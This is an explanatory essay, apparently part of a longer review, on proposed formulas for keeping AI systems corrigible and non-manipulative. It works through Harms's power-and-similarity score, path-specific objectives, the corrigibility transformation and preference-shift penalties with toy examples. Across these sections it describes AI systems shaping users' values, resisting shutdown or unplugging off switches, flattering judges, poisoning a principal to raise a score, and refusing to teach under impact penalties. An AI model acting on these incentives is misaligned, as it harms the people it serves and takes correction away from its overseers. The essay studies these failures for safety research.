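Another suggestion is a middle course in which the AI gradually learns which goals are likely and weights the sum accordingly. Switches that nobody cares about would then count for little, but value shaping could raise the score. Suppose the quiet room is hard to find, so readers get there half the time, while card players always find their table. If all the weight is on the person's current goal and ζ = 2, the sum is 0.25 for a reader and 1 for a card player. The assistant would gain 2 bits by turning a reader into a card player. Any score that depends on people's actual values, such as the one Harms drafted in 2024, needs some way to remove that incentive.

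## Can a penalty on changed values repair the objective?

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a score meant to register both choice steering and value shaping. One part measures the principal's power, and the other falls when the principal's values change. Harms lists Turner among his main influences in *0. CAST*, the introduction to the essay series that contains the score. But Turner measured how much a person could change an AI's policy, whereas Harms wanted to measure how much a person's actions bring the world in line with that person's values.

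### Power that runs through actions

Harms describes a person's situation with four quantities. The environment x is everything that shapes the person, from genes to brainwashing, including what the AI has done. The person's values v assign a number to every outcome. The action a is what the person does, and the domain d is the part of the world in question, such as what they eat. Values affect the domain mainly through actions, but they can also affect it directly, because body language reveals what people want.

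For a given environment and given values, the person's local power is

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d')]

E stands for an average, and the two outcomes arise as follows, with v' a second set of values drawn from a fixed distribution Q:

- d: the person acts on v, so a ~ P(A | x, v) and d ~ P(D | x, v', a)
- d': the person acts on v', so a' ~ P(A | x, v') and d' ~ P(D | x, v', a')

The formula evaluates both outcomes using v. Local power is therefore how much better the outcome is, by the person's own values, when their actions express those values rather than others. Anything that reads the person's values directly, rather than through their actions, reads v' in both cases.

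Harms had first tried comparing the person's action with doing nothing. He gave this up because an AI could watch someone's body language and, as soon as they did anything, rearrange the world to suit them. Nearly any action would then beat doing nothing, even though it wouldn't matter which one they took.

### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms's example is a queen called Alice, whose servants bring her broccoli, cake or pizza. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each other dish 5% of the time. The comparison values in Q are random whole numbers on the same scale, one for each dish.

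Careless servants bring Alice the dish she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time. She then gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. Her average dinner is worth 44.5. If her orders expressed random tastes, each dish would arrive equally often and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her local power is the difference between these averages, about 31.

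| What happens | Alice acts on her own tastes | Alice acts on random tastes | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants bring the right dish 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Servants always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Servants read her face and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| An AI makes her order pizza, whatever she likes | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The third case looks odd because these servants would bring Alice pizza every night. But they would also bring it if she ordered broccoli. The formula captures this by letting the servants read v' in both columns, so changing her orders has no effect. Harms wanted this result. In a discussion with a reader who thought a corrigible AI should just do what its principal wants, he pointed out that a machine confident that it knows best won't shut down when told to. Carey had found the same failure in assistance games.

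The last row covers Harms's reply to another reader, who asked why the AI wouldn't push people towards requests that are easy to satisfy, such as always ordering pizza. Harms replied that power depends on values causing actions. If Alice orders pizza no matter what she likes, her orders no longer express her values, and she has no power even if pizza is her favourite.

Choice steering therefore lowers this score, as it does in the corridor. Suppose the room a visitor wants is worth 1, every other room is worth 0, and Q gives all four rooms equal weight. The second term is then always 0.25, so a visitor's power, averaged over the rooms they might want, is their average success rate minus 0.25. It is 0.75 when everyone finds the right room, 0 after the sales talk for the first door, and −0.25 when the assistant talks each visitor into the door next to the right one. Unlike capability-based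 power, the score also doesn't reward an assistant for helping people who want the first room while hindering everyone else. In the unmarked corridor, success rates of 100% for the first room and 60% for the others average 70%, the same as with no assistant.

An AI maximising this score would still have a reason to withhold honest warnings. Suppose the other three rooms are on fire and every set of values in Q assigns a burning room −10. If nobody warns the visitors, each opens the door they had in mind, three in four walk into a fire, and average power is about 0.19. If the assistant warns them, they all take the first door, and average power falls to 0. The −10 doesn't affect either figure, because both terms include the same number of burnt visitors and their losses cancel in the subtraction.

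### Why the comparison values are fixed

If the objective compared Alice's values with those she is actually likely to have, which might seem more natural, an AI could gain by changing how predictable her values are. If everybody were certain that she loves pizza, the comparison values would be the same as her own, both terms would be 70, and she would have no local power even with perfect servants. An AI could raise the score by making her tastes unpredictable, and if it made every taste equally likely, her local power would average about 43. Where power is negative, as with the neighbouring doors, the AI would instead gain by making people's values more predictable.

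Harms avoids both incentives by fixing Q in advance. He suggests giving simple values more weight, because there are infinitely many possible sets of values and no even way to spread weight across them. He admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Power is then the average of local power over Q:

power(x) = E over v ~ Q of local power(x, v)

For the queen's household, it is about 43 with perfect servants and 23 with careless ones, whatever Alice actually likes.

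So changing Alice's tastes does not in itself affect the score. An AI has no reason to brainwash her for the sake of it, but also no reason to avoid brainwashing her as a side effect. Suppose hypnosis stops her ordering dishes by mistake, so that she always asks for her favourite, but also makes her love broccoli. Her power rises from about 43 to about 50, so an AI that maximised power would hypnotise her. Capability-based power does not penalise such side effects either.

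### Multiplying by similarity

Harms's repair compares what the AI does with a null policy, under which it does nothing. He calls the resulting rise in power "empowerment", but it isn't a channel capacity, so "power gain" is a safer name for it here. With π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the null policy,

power gain(π) = expected power under π − expected power under π₀

The second ingredient is the similarity between the principal's likely values under the two policies. P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the values the principal would actually have if the AI followed π. The similarity, written sim, is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. One version Harms mentions is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. He then defines

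manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −power gain(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

corrigibility(π) = power gain(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Suppose a visitor to the corridor would still prefer reading to cards with probability 90% if the assistant did nothing, but with probability 10% after the assistant had praised card games for weeks. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76, and the similarity is e^(−1.76), or about 0.17. If the visitor has lost no power, the manipulation score is 1/0.17 − 1, or about 4.8. Honest directions that raise success rates from 70% to 95% have a power gain of 0.25. If they don't change the visitor's tastes, their corrigibility score is also 0.25. When the same directions are combined with the praise for card games, the corrigibility score is 0.04.

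Harms multiplied the two parts because he didn't know how much change in values 15 units of empowerment should be worth. But multiplying them also fixes a trade-off between them. Halving the similarity raises the score whenever it more than doubles the power gain, so the penalty is weakest against an AI that can greatly increase the principal's power. A policy that barely changed the principal's values and had a power gain of 10 would lose to one that had a power gain of 60 and changed those values as drastically as in the example, because 60 × 0.17 is a little over 10.

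Harms tried the score on the shutdown-button problem of Soares and colleagues. The score does not separately reward the AI for being left on, so the AI has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Even if it were almost sure that the principal wanted it off, it would wait to be told, since shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to any other order. While waiting, it would keep the button working and help the principal say clearly what they wanted. This is an improvement over the manipulative plans that Soares and colleagues found. But the AI spends its first turn preparing for orders, whereas in the original problem it is supposed to do useful work until somebody stops it. Representing that requires more than one round of orders.

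### What the penalty gets wrong

The similarity term falls whenever the principal's values change, whatever the cause. Harms himself noted that this discourages an AI from helping people develop their values in ways they would welcome, even by talking about the history of philosophy. It might also reward undoing such changes. If a conversation last year made the principal care more about strangers, the AI could bring their values closer to the comparison case by brainwashing them into caring less again.

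*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that Harms understated the problem, because plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the sub-goals they adopt to get those things. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, even though he would then change his plan to go there. But it shouldn't tell him intense stories about pigs suffering in order to change how much he cares about pigs.

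Byrnes asked Harms to explain this distinction further, and Harms described a recent drive home. He had planned to go through a small town but took a detour when he learned that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his route but not how he judged outcomes. Byrnes added a note to his essay saying that his original wording might have been an overstatement, although he still had no idea how to give an AI a goal that depended on such an abstract distinction.

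The reply works for most everyday information, but the stories about pigs are harder to classify. A listener who already cares about all suffering, and only now learns how pigs live, has changed a plan, while one who had never cared about animals may have acquired a new value. The AI would have to know the listener's terminal values to tell which change a story had caused.

The penalty causes a worse problem when the AI could protect the principal from other people. One reader noticed that the AI has to keep the principal's values close to what they would have been without it, even if someone else would have manipulated them. Suppose a propagandist would turn the principal from a reader into a card player with probability 90%, and the AI could reduce that to 10%. The similarity is 0.17, the same as if the AI had raised the probability from 10% to 90%. Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't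 even let the principal use a general tool it had built, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme, the AI might manipulate the principal on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

Using the null policy as the baseline can also reward manipulation over long periods. If an AI did nothing, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If that second AI would have gradually changed their values, the first can raise its similarity score by causing the same change. And if the second would have been copying a third in the same way, the expected brainwashing could reinforce itself.

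The reader who raised the propagandist example was also disappointed for a more basic reason. Corrigibility had seemed to offer a way to avoid having to understand human values, but preventing an AI from manipulating values requires some understanding of what they are. The reader thought there had been essentially no progress on this for years. Harms conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of the principal's values to avoid disturbing them, but he still thought it was an advantage that designers wouldn't have to supply one in advance. That advantage is smaller than the one option-preserving objectives were originally meant to provide. Power uses only the fixed list Q, but P(V | π) is an estimate of what this particular person wants, and an AI with a bad estimate would protect the wrong values.

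The principal's present wishes might settle which changes are acceptable. One reader suggested that an AI that always does what its principal currently wants would not manipulate a principal who objected to manipulation. Harms imagined wanting, on Monday, to become someone who enjoys exercise on Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that served his underlying wish might make the change anyway. He thought a corrigible AI should follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust was unjustified. The reader answered that an AI faced with such mixed wishes should ask. Other suggestions, such as a budget of permitted influence for each instruction, would replace the comparison to the null policy.

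### Only the present moment

So far the principal has had one set of values and acted once. Harms extended the score to T moments by adding up a separate product for each:

average corrigibility(π) = (1/T) Σ_t power gain_t(π) × sim(P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π₀))

He was unhappy with the result. The score gives every moment the same weight, so if someone orders the AI to make paperclips and later changes their mind, their earlier self still counts as much as their later one. The AI might also refuse an order to shut down, because obeying would deprive the principal's future selves of a powerful servant. It might even refuse to spend resources that those future selves could want. Because the score treats their values as random draws from Q, the AI would ignore any evidence about what the principal will really want.

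Adding up products also gives the AI an incentive to change the principal's values when the power gain is negative. Suppose a policy has a power gain of 30 on Monday and −10 on Tuesday, and doesn't change the principal's values. It scores (30 − 10)/2 = 10. If the AI also overwrites the principal's values on Tuesday, so that the similarity falls to 0.1, Tuesday's product becomes −1 and the score rises to 14.5. This wouldn't happen in the version with a single moment, because the AI could always avoid a negative score by doing nothing.

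Harms therefore suggested putting most of the weight on the present. An AI can't know for certain what time it is, so it would estimate the time from its clock and memories and weight each moment by how likely it is to be now. The null policy would also apply only to the present moment. To explain the comparison, he imagined an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and has a 1 in 10^30 chance of freezing for that minute. The comparison values are those the principal would have if the coin had just frozen the AI.

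Comparing the principal's values with those they would have if the AI were paused for one minute deals with several of the objections. If the principal asks for a fortress against propagandists, the AI can build it. Over the years the principal's values will diverge from what they would have been without any help, but a one-minute pause would hardly change them. The AI also has no reason to undo last year's philosophy lessons, because the principal would keep what they had learned even if the AI were paused. It doesn't need to imitate a successor either, because nobody would build one in a minute.

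Unfortunately, most value shaping would also go almost unpenalized under this comparison. If an assistant is slowly talking someone out of reading, the person's values are almost the same whether or not it falls silent for a minute, so the similarity stays close to 1 throughout. Harms considered adding a smoothed penalty for manipulating the principal's past and future selves, but didn't work out how to do this without bringing back the problems of the long comparison.

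Another reader worried that an AI concerned only with today's principal would modify itself today so that it never served tomorrow's. Harms thought a truly corrigible AI would instead point out the conflict as a possible flaw. The formula's implications depend on how people with different values in Q would act. If almost everyone who says "make paperclips" values nothing else, the AI should conclude from the order that it ought to ignore any later change of mind. Harms accepted that this would be a problem.

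### A reward for ruining everything

Harms withdrew the formula in 2025 because he found a more serious flaw while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. The flaw is in the definition of power, so changing the similarity term or time period can't remove it.

Suppose Alice now has a single cook, an AI that can hear her order and read her tastes. There are four dishes, each equally likely to be someone's favourite. A person's favourite is worth 100 to them, any other dish is worth 0, and a poisoned dinner is worth −100 to everyone. Alice always orders her favourite.

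An obedient cook serves whatever she orders. The first term of the formula is 100 because she orders by her own tastes. In the second term she orders by random tastes, which match her own a quarter of the time, so that term is 25 and her power is the difference, 75.

Now consider another cook, which poisons the dinner if the order matches the tastes it reads in Alice's face. Otherwise, it serves the order. In the first term, the order comes from v and the tastes come from v'. These are separate random draws, so they differ three times in four. Alice gets her favourite when they differ and poison when they match, for an average of 50. In the second term, the order and the tastes both come from v', so they always match. Alice always gets poison, and the term is −100.

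| The cook's rule | First term | Second term | Power | What Alice really eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the order | 100 | 25 | 75 | Her favourite |
| Poison the dinner if her order matches her tastes, otherwise serve the order | 50 | −100 | 150 | Poison |

The second cook scores twice as much. In reality people's orders nearly always match their tastes, so this cook would poison Alice every night. It obeys only when the order and the tastes don't match, which the formula includes but which seldom happens. The similarity term doesn't help, since Alice's tastes haven't changed.

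Harms had believed that the AI couldn't do much damage through the second term. The AI sees only v' in that term, and he thought it would need to know v to produce an outcome that v rates badly. But it doesn't need to know v if some outcomes are terrible by most of the values in Q. An AI with control over the world would find the outcomes that typical values abhor most and bring them about whenever people asked for what they really wanted. One easy way would be to make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage. Harms also mentioned torture. In his original essay, he had noted a "somewhat worrying" possibility that the second term would reward making some outcomes worse, but he hadn't followed it through.

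His simplest patch drops the second term and maximises the average of v(d). The obedient cook then scores 100 and the poisoner 50. The patch would also fix the corridor fire example, where a warning would now raise the score from −7.25 to 0.25. But Harms worried that if an order didn't make clear what the principal values, the AI would do whatever suits most simple values. That might mean accumulating power until somebody clarified the order.

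A second patch keeps the subtraction but has the AI read a third, independent set of values in the second term, so the AI can no longer infer from the match which term it is in. With this change, the obedient cook scores 75 and the poisoner about 56. Harms thought the patch was too complicated and doubted that it captured what power means.

Both patches rank the cooks correctly, but only because the menu is short. With 1,000 dishes instead of four, the obedient cook's lead shrinks to 0.2 points under the first patch and 0.1 under the second. In real life, people almost always order what they like, but these formulas draw orders and tastes at random, so the two match less often as the number of possible tastes grows. A tiny side benefit could therefore outweigh the reason not to poison the principal. Harms observed that an AI can't rely on the assumption that it doesn't know what the person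 wants and would have to learn to ignore this knowledge, but neither patch gives it much reason to do so.

### What Harms kept

Harms concluded that he should discard the formulas "except to use as a cautionary tale". His conclusion also undercuts the training reward that Potham and Harms had suggested earlier that year. As far as Harms knew, no other reader had noticed the error, though few had checked the mathematics closely.

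He also revised his account of how developers might reach a corrigible AI. The hope had been that an almost corrigible system would help them find its remaining faults, and so move towards full corrigibility like a ball rolling into a basin. Jeremy Gillen persuaded him that a system whose behaviour is nearly right may need a completely different design to become fully right, and that such a large change could make it worse. Developers may also fix every fault they can see while others remain, and discover those only by using the system. With a very capable AI, that could be catastrophic, so developers would need a much better theory of what to look for.

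Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than the whole of human values, because he considers it simpler and expects that people would be more likely to recover if training narrowly missed it. He also still thinks it should be an AI's only goal. These views don't depend on the formula. In 2024 he had already advised against making his equations central to training, and preferred to have an AI imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour.

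That leaves the examples to define manipulation. One reader feared that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that luck would determine which one the AI learned. Harms agreed that they would be a hodgepodge at first. He would start with a narrow set of familiar tasks, try to list everything that would count as manipulation in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else, relaxing this only gradually. The plan seems sensible for a weak system, but an assistant whose job is to explain unfamiliar things can't stay passive for long. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed from Harms's proposal, and there were no benchmarks or training runs to show whether an AI could learn corrigibility this way.

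## What other conditions against manipulation have been proposed?

Teaching is a hard test for any rule against manipulation, because a good teacher can change what a student cares about without doing anything wrong. Suppose Ruth gives to charity only in her own town, and she asks an assistant to teach her moral philosophy. By the end, she may care as much about strangers abroad as about people in her town.

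The assistant can choose among three courses, all containing only true statements. The balanced course presents each view through its best defenders. The preachy course argues for helping strangers and irritates anyone who isn't already convinced. The charming course is just as one-sided, but everybody enjoys it because its stories are so good. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance that Ruth's values change | Her rating out of 10 if they don't | Her rating if they do |
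|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced course | 40% | 7 | 7 |
| Preachy course | 90% | 4 | 9 |
| Charming course | 90% | 8 | 8 |

If an assistant's reward is Ruth's rating at the end of the year, its expected reward is 7 for the balanced course, 8 for the charming one and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 for the preachy one. It would choose the preachy course because changing her values makes her easier to please. By her present values, that course is worse than no lessons at all.

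### No credit for changed values

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system calculates its reward as though its actions left the delicate part alone. If Z is the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā a default action, then

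value of a = expected reward if the system does a while Z develops as it would have under ā

The name "path-specific" refers to the paths from action to reward in a causal diagram. This calculation cuts those that run through Z.

In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects 10. A robot that calculates its reward as if the person stayed put gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this robot takes the short way.

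For Ruth, Z is her values and the default is no lessons, under which her values have a 10% chance of changing. The preachy course is now worth only 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.5, so the assistant no longer gains by converting her. But the charming course is still worth 8, because she would enjoy it whatever her values were. The assistant therefore chooses the charming course, which still has a 90% chance of changing her values.

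Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut for someone who uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already live among influences that pull in many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove.

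Their own test involved an unstable system, a simulated recommender whose users became slightly more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and hardly affected accuracy. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the system picked topics at random. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed people the same topics more often.

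The method also relies heavily on simulation. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the value, because nobody can observe a world in which Ruth takes the course but her values develop as if she hadn't. Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they list Ruth's values but not her beliefs, the assistant could still gain by misleading her about which charities do any good.

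### No reason to prevent a correction

Ruth might notice the slant and ask for the other side of the argument. An assistant that expects high ratings from its present plan has a reason to talk her out of asking. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to rebuild a goal so that a system has no reason to resist changes to it. Let Q be the total reward that the system expects under its original goal. The system gets an option to refuse any update to its goal at no cost, and its new reward is

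Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

The first term is the same whether or not the system really refuses, and δ is a small bonus for accepting. The system optimizes only this immediate reward, so it has no incentive to keep its goal for later.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, somebody is about to stop the system, and unplugging the off switch lowers the system's score by 1. Under the original goal, the system gets 10 if it ignores the order to stop, 9 if it unplugs the switch, and 0 if it leaves the switch alone and obeys. With δ = 0.1, leaving the switch alone and obeying is worth 10.1, while unplugging it is worth at most 9.1. The system therefore works on the task and stops when told.

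Under the new goal, talking someone out of a correction takes effort and gains the AI nothing, just like unplugging the switch. However, Hudson notes that the goal does not strictly discourage effortless ways of preventing updates. Designers can make a physical switch difficult to tamper with. Making reassurance difficult is harder, because an assistant that is already talking can say a soothing sentence as easily as a neutral one.

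By design, the transformation also preserves everything else the original goal would lead the system to do. Ruth's assistant would still teach the preachy course for its expected rating of 8.5, and would change this only if she asked. After a few months of the course, she might not want to ask. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to ask.

### A natural baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed another approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They named some changes in people's preferences that they considered fairly safe and penalised departures from them, without trying to define bad changes. The crudest safe option is no change at all. A better one is the "natural" shift, ideally the shift that would occur in a person who could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody has data on such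 people, so the paper uses a person who receives random recommendations instead.

The distance from a safe development is

D = Σ_t E[r(x_t, u_t) − r(x_t, u_t^safe)]

Here x_t is the item the person chooses at time t, u_t is their preferences at that time, u_t^safe is the preferences they would have had by then under the safe development, and r is how much a person with given preferences values the item. D is large if people come to enjoy things they would otherwise have disliked. In training, the system maximises a weighted sum of r under people's current, initial and natural preferences.

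In a simulation, a recommender that planned ahead without this penalty shifted users' tastes towards ones that made their choices easier to predict. It scored 7.49 by their final tastes, but −0.08 by their initial tastes and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

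Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they knew the users' true preferences. A real company would have to estimate those preferences from clicks. When the researchers did this, the penalised system still ranked above the manipulative one. But the manipulative system's estimated scores were 1.28 by users' initial tastes and 2.05 by their natural tastes. Its true scores were slightly below zero and −1.09, so a company that relied on the estimates might have thought the system harmless.

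With equal weights, the balanced course scores 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 for Ruth, and the preachy one 8.5 + 4 + 4.5 = 17. The charming course wins with 24. Its D is zero even though it usually changes her values, because D depends on whether her unchanged self would have liked the lessons. (Harms's similarity term would register the change, but would also penalise the balanced course.)

The penalty can also keep the assistant from giving people what they want after they change. Suppose the balanced course does change Ruth, and she asks for an advanced course on global poverty that she would rate 10 and her earlier self 3. Its total is 10 + 3 + 3.7 = 16.7, so the assistant would repeat the balanced course instead. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

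### Which version of a person should count?

Adding up three versions of a person's preferences is a compromise, and someone has to choose the weights. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for a principled choice by comparing eight rules, and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or forbids almost everything.

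One of their examples is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first one scores -100 by his original values, but each later one scores 100 by his new values. If each moment is scored by the values Bob has at that moment, as when a recommender adds up clicks, the system gains from converting him once it plans three steps ahead. If only his final values count, it gains immediately. The paper compares this second rule to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge finished answers. A chatbot trained this way can score higher by winning the judge over, which may help explain flattery.

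A system that counts only a person's initial values can stop him from changing his mind, even though this rule seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his values, it will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he ever has doubts. The rule also doesn't always preserve a person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

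Three other rules have similar problems:

- Using the values a person would have had without the system prevents the system from helping them do any better than that, and it would still make Derek a poet.
- Looking only one step ahead rules out slow campaigns of influence, but it also hides long-term costs. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later.
- Choosing one set of values as the correct one works only if somebody chooses well.

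Carroll and colleagues proposed the remaining two rules themselves. One maximises satisfaction at each moment but allows only policies under which people's values develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. The other rule requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every set of values θ the person could come to have

where EU_θ is expected utility by the values θ, π is the system's policy and π₀ is inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. This resembles Turner's non-obstruction, with a person's possible future selves in place of possible goals. It is also very cautious, and Bob's system could do nothing.

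With the ratings in the example, none of the eight rules would lead Ruth's assistant to the balanced course. The rules that count momentary or final values favour the preachy course. The rule that protects the natural development of values forbids all three courses, because each raises the chance of change above 10%. The last rule excludes the preachy course because Ruth's unchanged self would rate it below having no lessons. It also excludes the balanced course, because both of her selves enjoy the charming one more. Yet it would allow a mix of three preachy lessons for every charming one, a mix her two selves would rate at 5 and 8.75 on average.

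If asked beforehand, Ruth might well say that a fair hearing mattered more to her than an enjoyable year. Her ratings could reflect this if she noticed the slant. But the model cannot directly score a change from one set of values to another, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. They also show that the same mathematical structure can describe both a story where the influence looks sinister and one where it looks desirable, so knowing everyone's preferences at every moment would not settle which ones should count.

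### Keeping the person able to stop it

Shutdown instructability, the condition that Carey and Everitt defined, limits influence on one decision only, which is whether to stop the system. For Ruth, its vigilance requirement is that

if E[U | what she knows] < E[U if the system stops | what she knows], then she asks it to stop

U is her true utility. The expectations are based on what the system will actually do, so it can't meet the condition by hiding its plans from her. Together with the caution requirement, the condition rules out using threats, deception or missing information to avoid shutdown, which is the influence that worried Carey and Everitt most.

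The condition concerns a system's actions and their results, whereas Soares and colleagues had said that a system must not *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Testers therefore don't need to establish the system's intentions. The results also depend on the person, so the same assistant could pass with an attentive user and fail with a distracted one.

By Ruth's present values, the preachy course is worth 4 and stopping it is worth 5, so a vigilant Ruth would stop it. If the course converts her first, she will rate it 9 and carry on. Whether that counts as a lapse in vigilance depends on whether U represents her present values or her converted ones, which the definition doesn't specify. The charming course passes because it is worth more than stopping by either set of values. Even the preachy course would pass if it came with something else that Ruth valued at 2 points.

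The condition is also one-sided, because someone who always asks the system to stop counts as vigilant. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a system could manipulate a person into vigilance if it did enough good to compensate. Making Ruth groundlessly suspicious of her assistant would not by itself violate the condition.

To apply the condition without knowing U, they suggest approximations such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and tools that detect lying by inspecting a system's internal workings. They expect some of these methods not to satisfy the condition, because it requires vigilance with certainty.

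### Truth ranked above usefulness

Nayebi's framework, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps safety requirements separate from the task. It gives the system five scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The weights ensure that success at the task can't make up for a lie. The truthfulness score is

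+1 if every message the assistant sends is true, and −1 otherwise

and its weight α₃ must satisfy α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, where α₄ and α₅ are the weights on low impact and the task, and B is the largest possible size of the task reward. A lie costs 2α₃. The most it could gain is α₄ through lower impact and 2Bα₅ through the task. If the three weights are 4, 3 and 1 and B is 1, a lie costs 8 and gains at most 5. This is a real improvement on a single blended reward, in which enough approval could pay for a lie.

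But true statements can steer people, as the plane-crash stories did, and all three of Ruth's courses score +1. Saying nothing scores +1 too, because an empty set of messages contains no false ones, so leaving out an argument doesn't lower the assistant's score. The score also applies only to statements about the state of the world and what the assistant has observed. It is not obvious how to score the claim that strangers matter as much as neighbours, which is the kind of claim a moral philosophy course is about.

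The low-impact score could in principle fill the gap. It takes a list of quantities that the designer chooses and compares what the assistant expects each to be if it acts with what it expects if it does nothing. One of the paper's examples is whether the assistant's own values stay the same, and a designer could add whether Ruth's do. But low impact ranks above usefulness, so an assistant that strictly followed this order would then refuse to teach her.

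### An allowance of influence

A reader of Harms's essay suggested a compromise, using a philosophy lesson as the example. Someone who asks for lessons has accepted some influence, so the assistant should exert about as much as the request normally involves. It should neither go out of its way to prevent the person from changing their mind nor push them with subtly chosen explanations. It could consider several straightforward ways of carrying out the instruction, estimate how much each would change the person's values, and prefer one near the middle. It would ask before using much more or less influence than that.

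The reader didn't give a formula, but a simple version would be

penalty = |change in values under this plan − typical change under ordinary ways of following the instruction|

If ordinary philosophy courses typically change the values of 40% of people like Ruth, the balanced course receives no penalty. The preachy and charming courses both exceed that rate by 50 percentage points, and refusing to teach her falls 30 points short of it. This is the only condition so far that penalizes both too much influence and too little.

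Harms thought something like this might work but worried about the details. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to AIs that brainwash the people they serve. An assistant allowed a certain amount of influence might sell it to the propagandist, so the instruction would have to govern both how much influence the assistant uses and how it uses it. He still found it promising for instructions to carry a degree of approved influence.

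His example shows that measuring the amount of influence does not capture its direction. A course that turned 40% of its students towards the propagandist's favourite cause would receive no penalty under the simple formula. The assistant could compare the values that students end up with as well as how many of them change. That would help only if ordinary courses were fair. Where a government writes all the textbooks, the typical course may be propaganda. There is also no settled practice yet for a tutor that is available every evening and remembers everything its student has said.

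The next table shows which course each condition would lead to if the assistant otherwise wanted the highest rating from Ruth.

| Condition | Balanced | Preachy | Charming | Course chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8.5 | 8 | Preachy |
| Corrigibility transformation | 7 | 8.5 | 8 | Preachy, until Ruth asks for a change |
| Path-specific objective | 7 | 4.5 | 8 | Charming |
| Penalty on unnatural shifts | 21 | 17 | 24 | Charming |
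| Shutdown instructability, by Ruth's present values | Passes | Ruth should stop it | Passes | Charming |
| Truthfulness ranked above the task | Passes | Passes | Passes | Preachy |
| Allowance of influence | Passes | Fails | Fails | Balanced |

The allowance gives the best result here because it borrows a standard of fairness from ordinary teachers.

### A pleasant hour's conversation

The charming course is a mild version of a problem in *The limits of corrigibility*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018). Armstrong imagines the valet of an ageing billionaire who is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by choosing which pictures go on top.

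A representative selection seems the honest answer, but it isn't clear what the selection should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows the billionaire also likes flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but have a flattering and inaccurate memory of what he was like then.

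If the billionaire instead asks the valet what makes a good charity, the valet has even more power. He could emphasise administrative costs, appeal to the old man's emotions, or steer him towards health or animal charities. Each would fit the vague ideas the billionaire already has.

Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, it wouldn't need those methods, and no list of forbidden ones could be complete. If it could also foresee the effect of every phrasing, no phrasing would be neutral, because the AI would be choosing the result along with the words. Armstrong concludes that corrigibility has to depend on outcomes, meaning how the person's eventual beliefs and values compare with some ideal. An AI that could make that comparison would already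 have learned most of what it needed to know about human values, and might as well pursue them directly.

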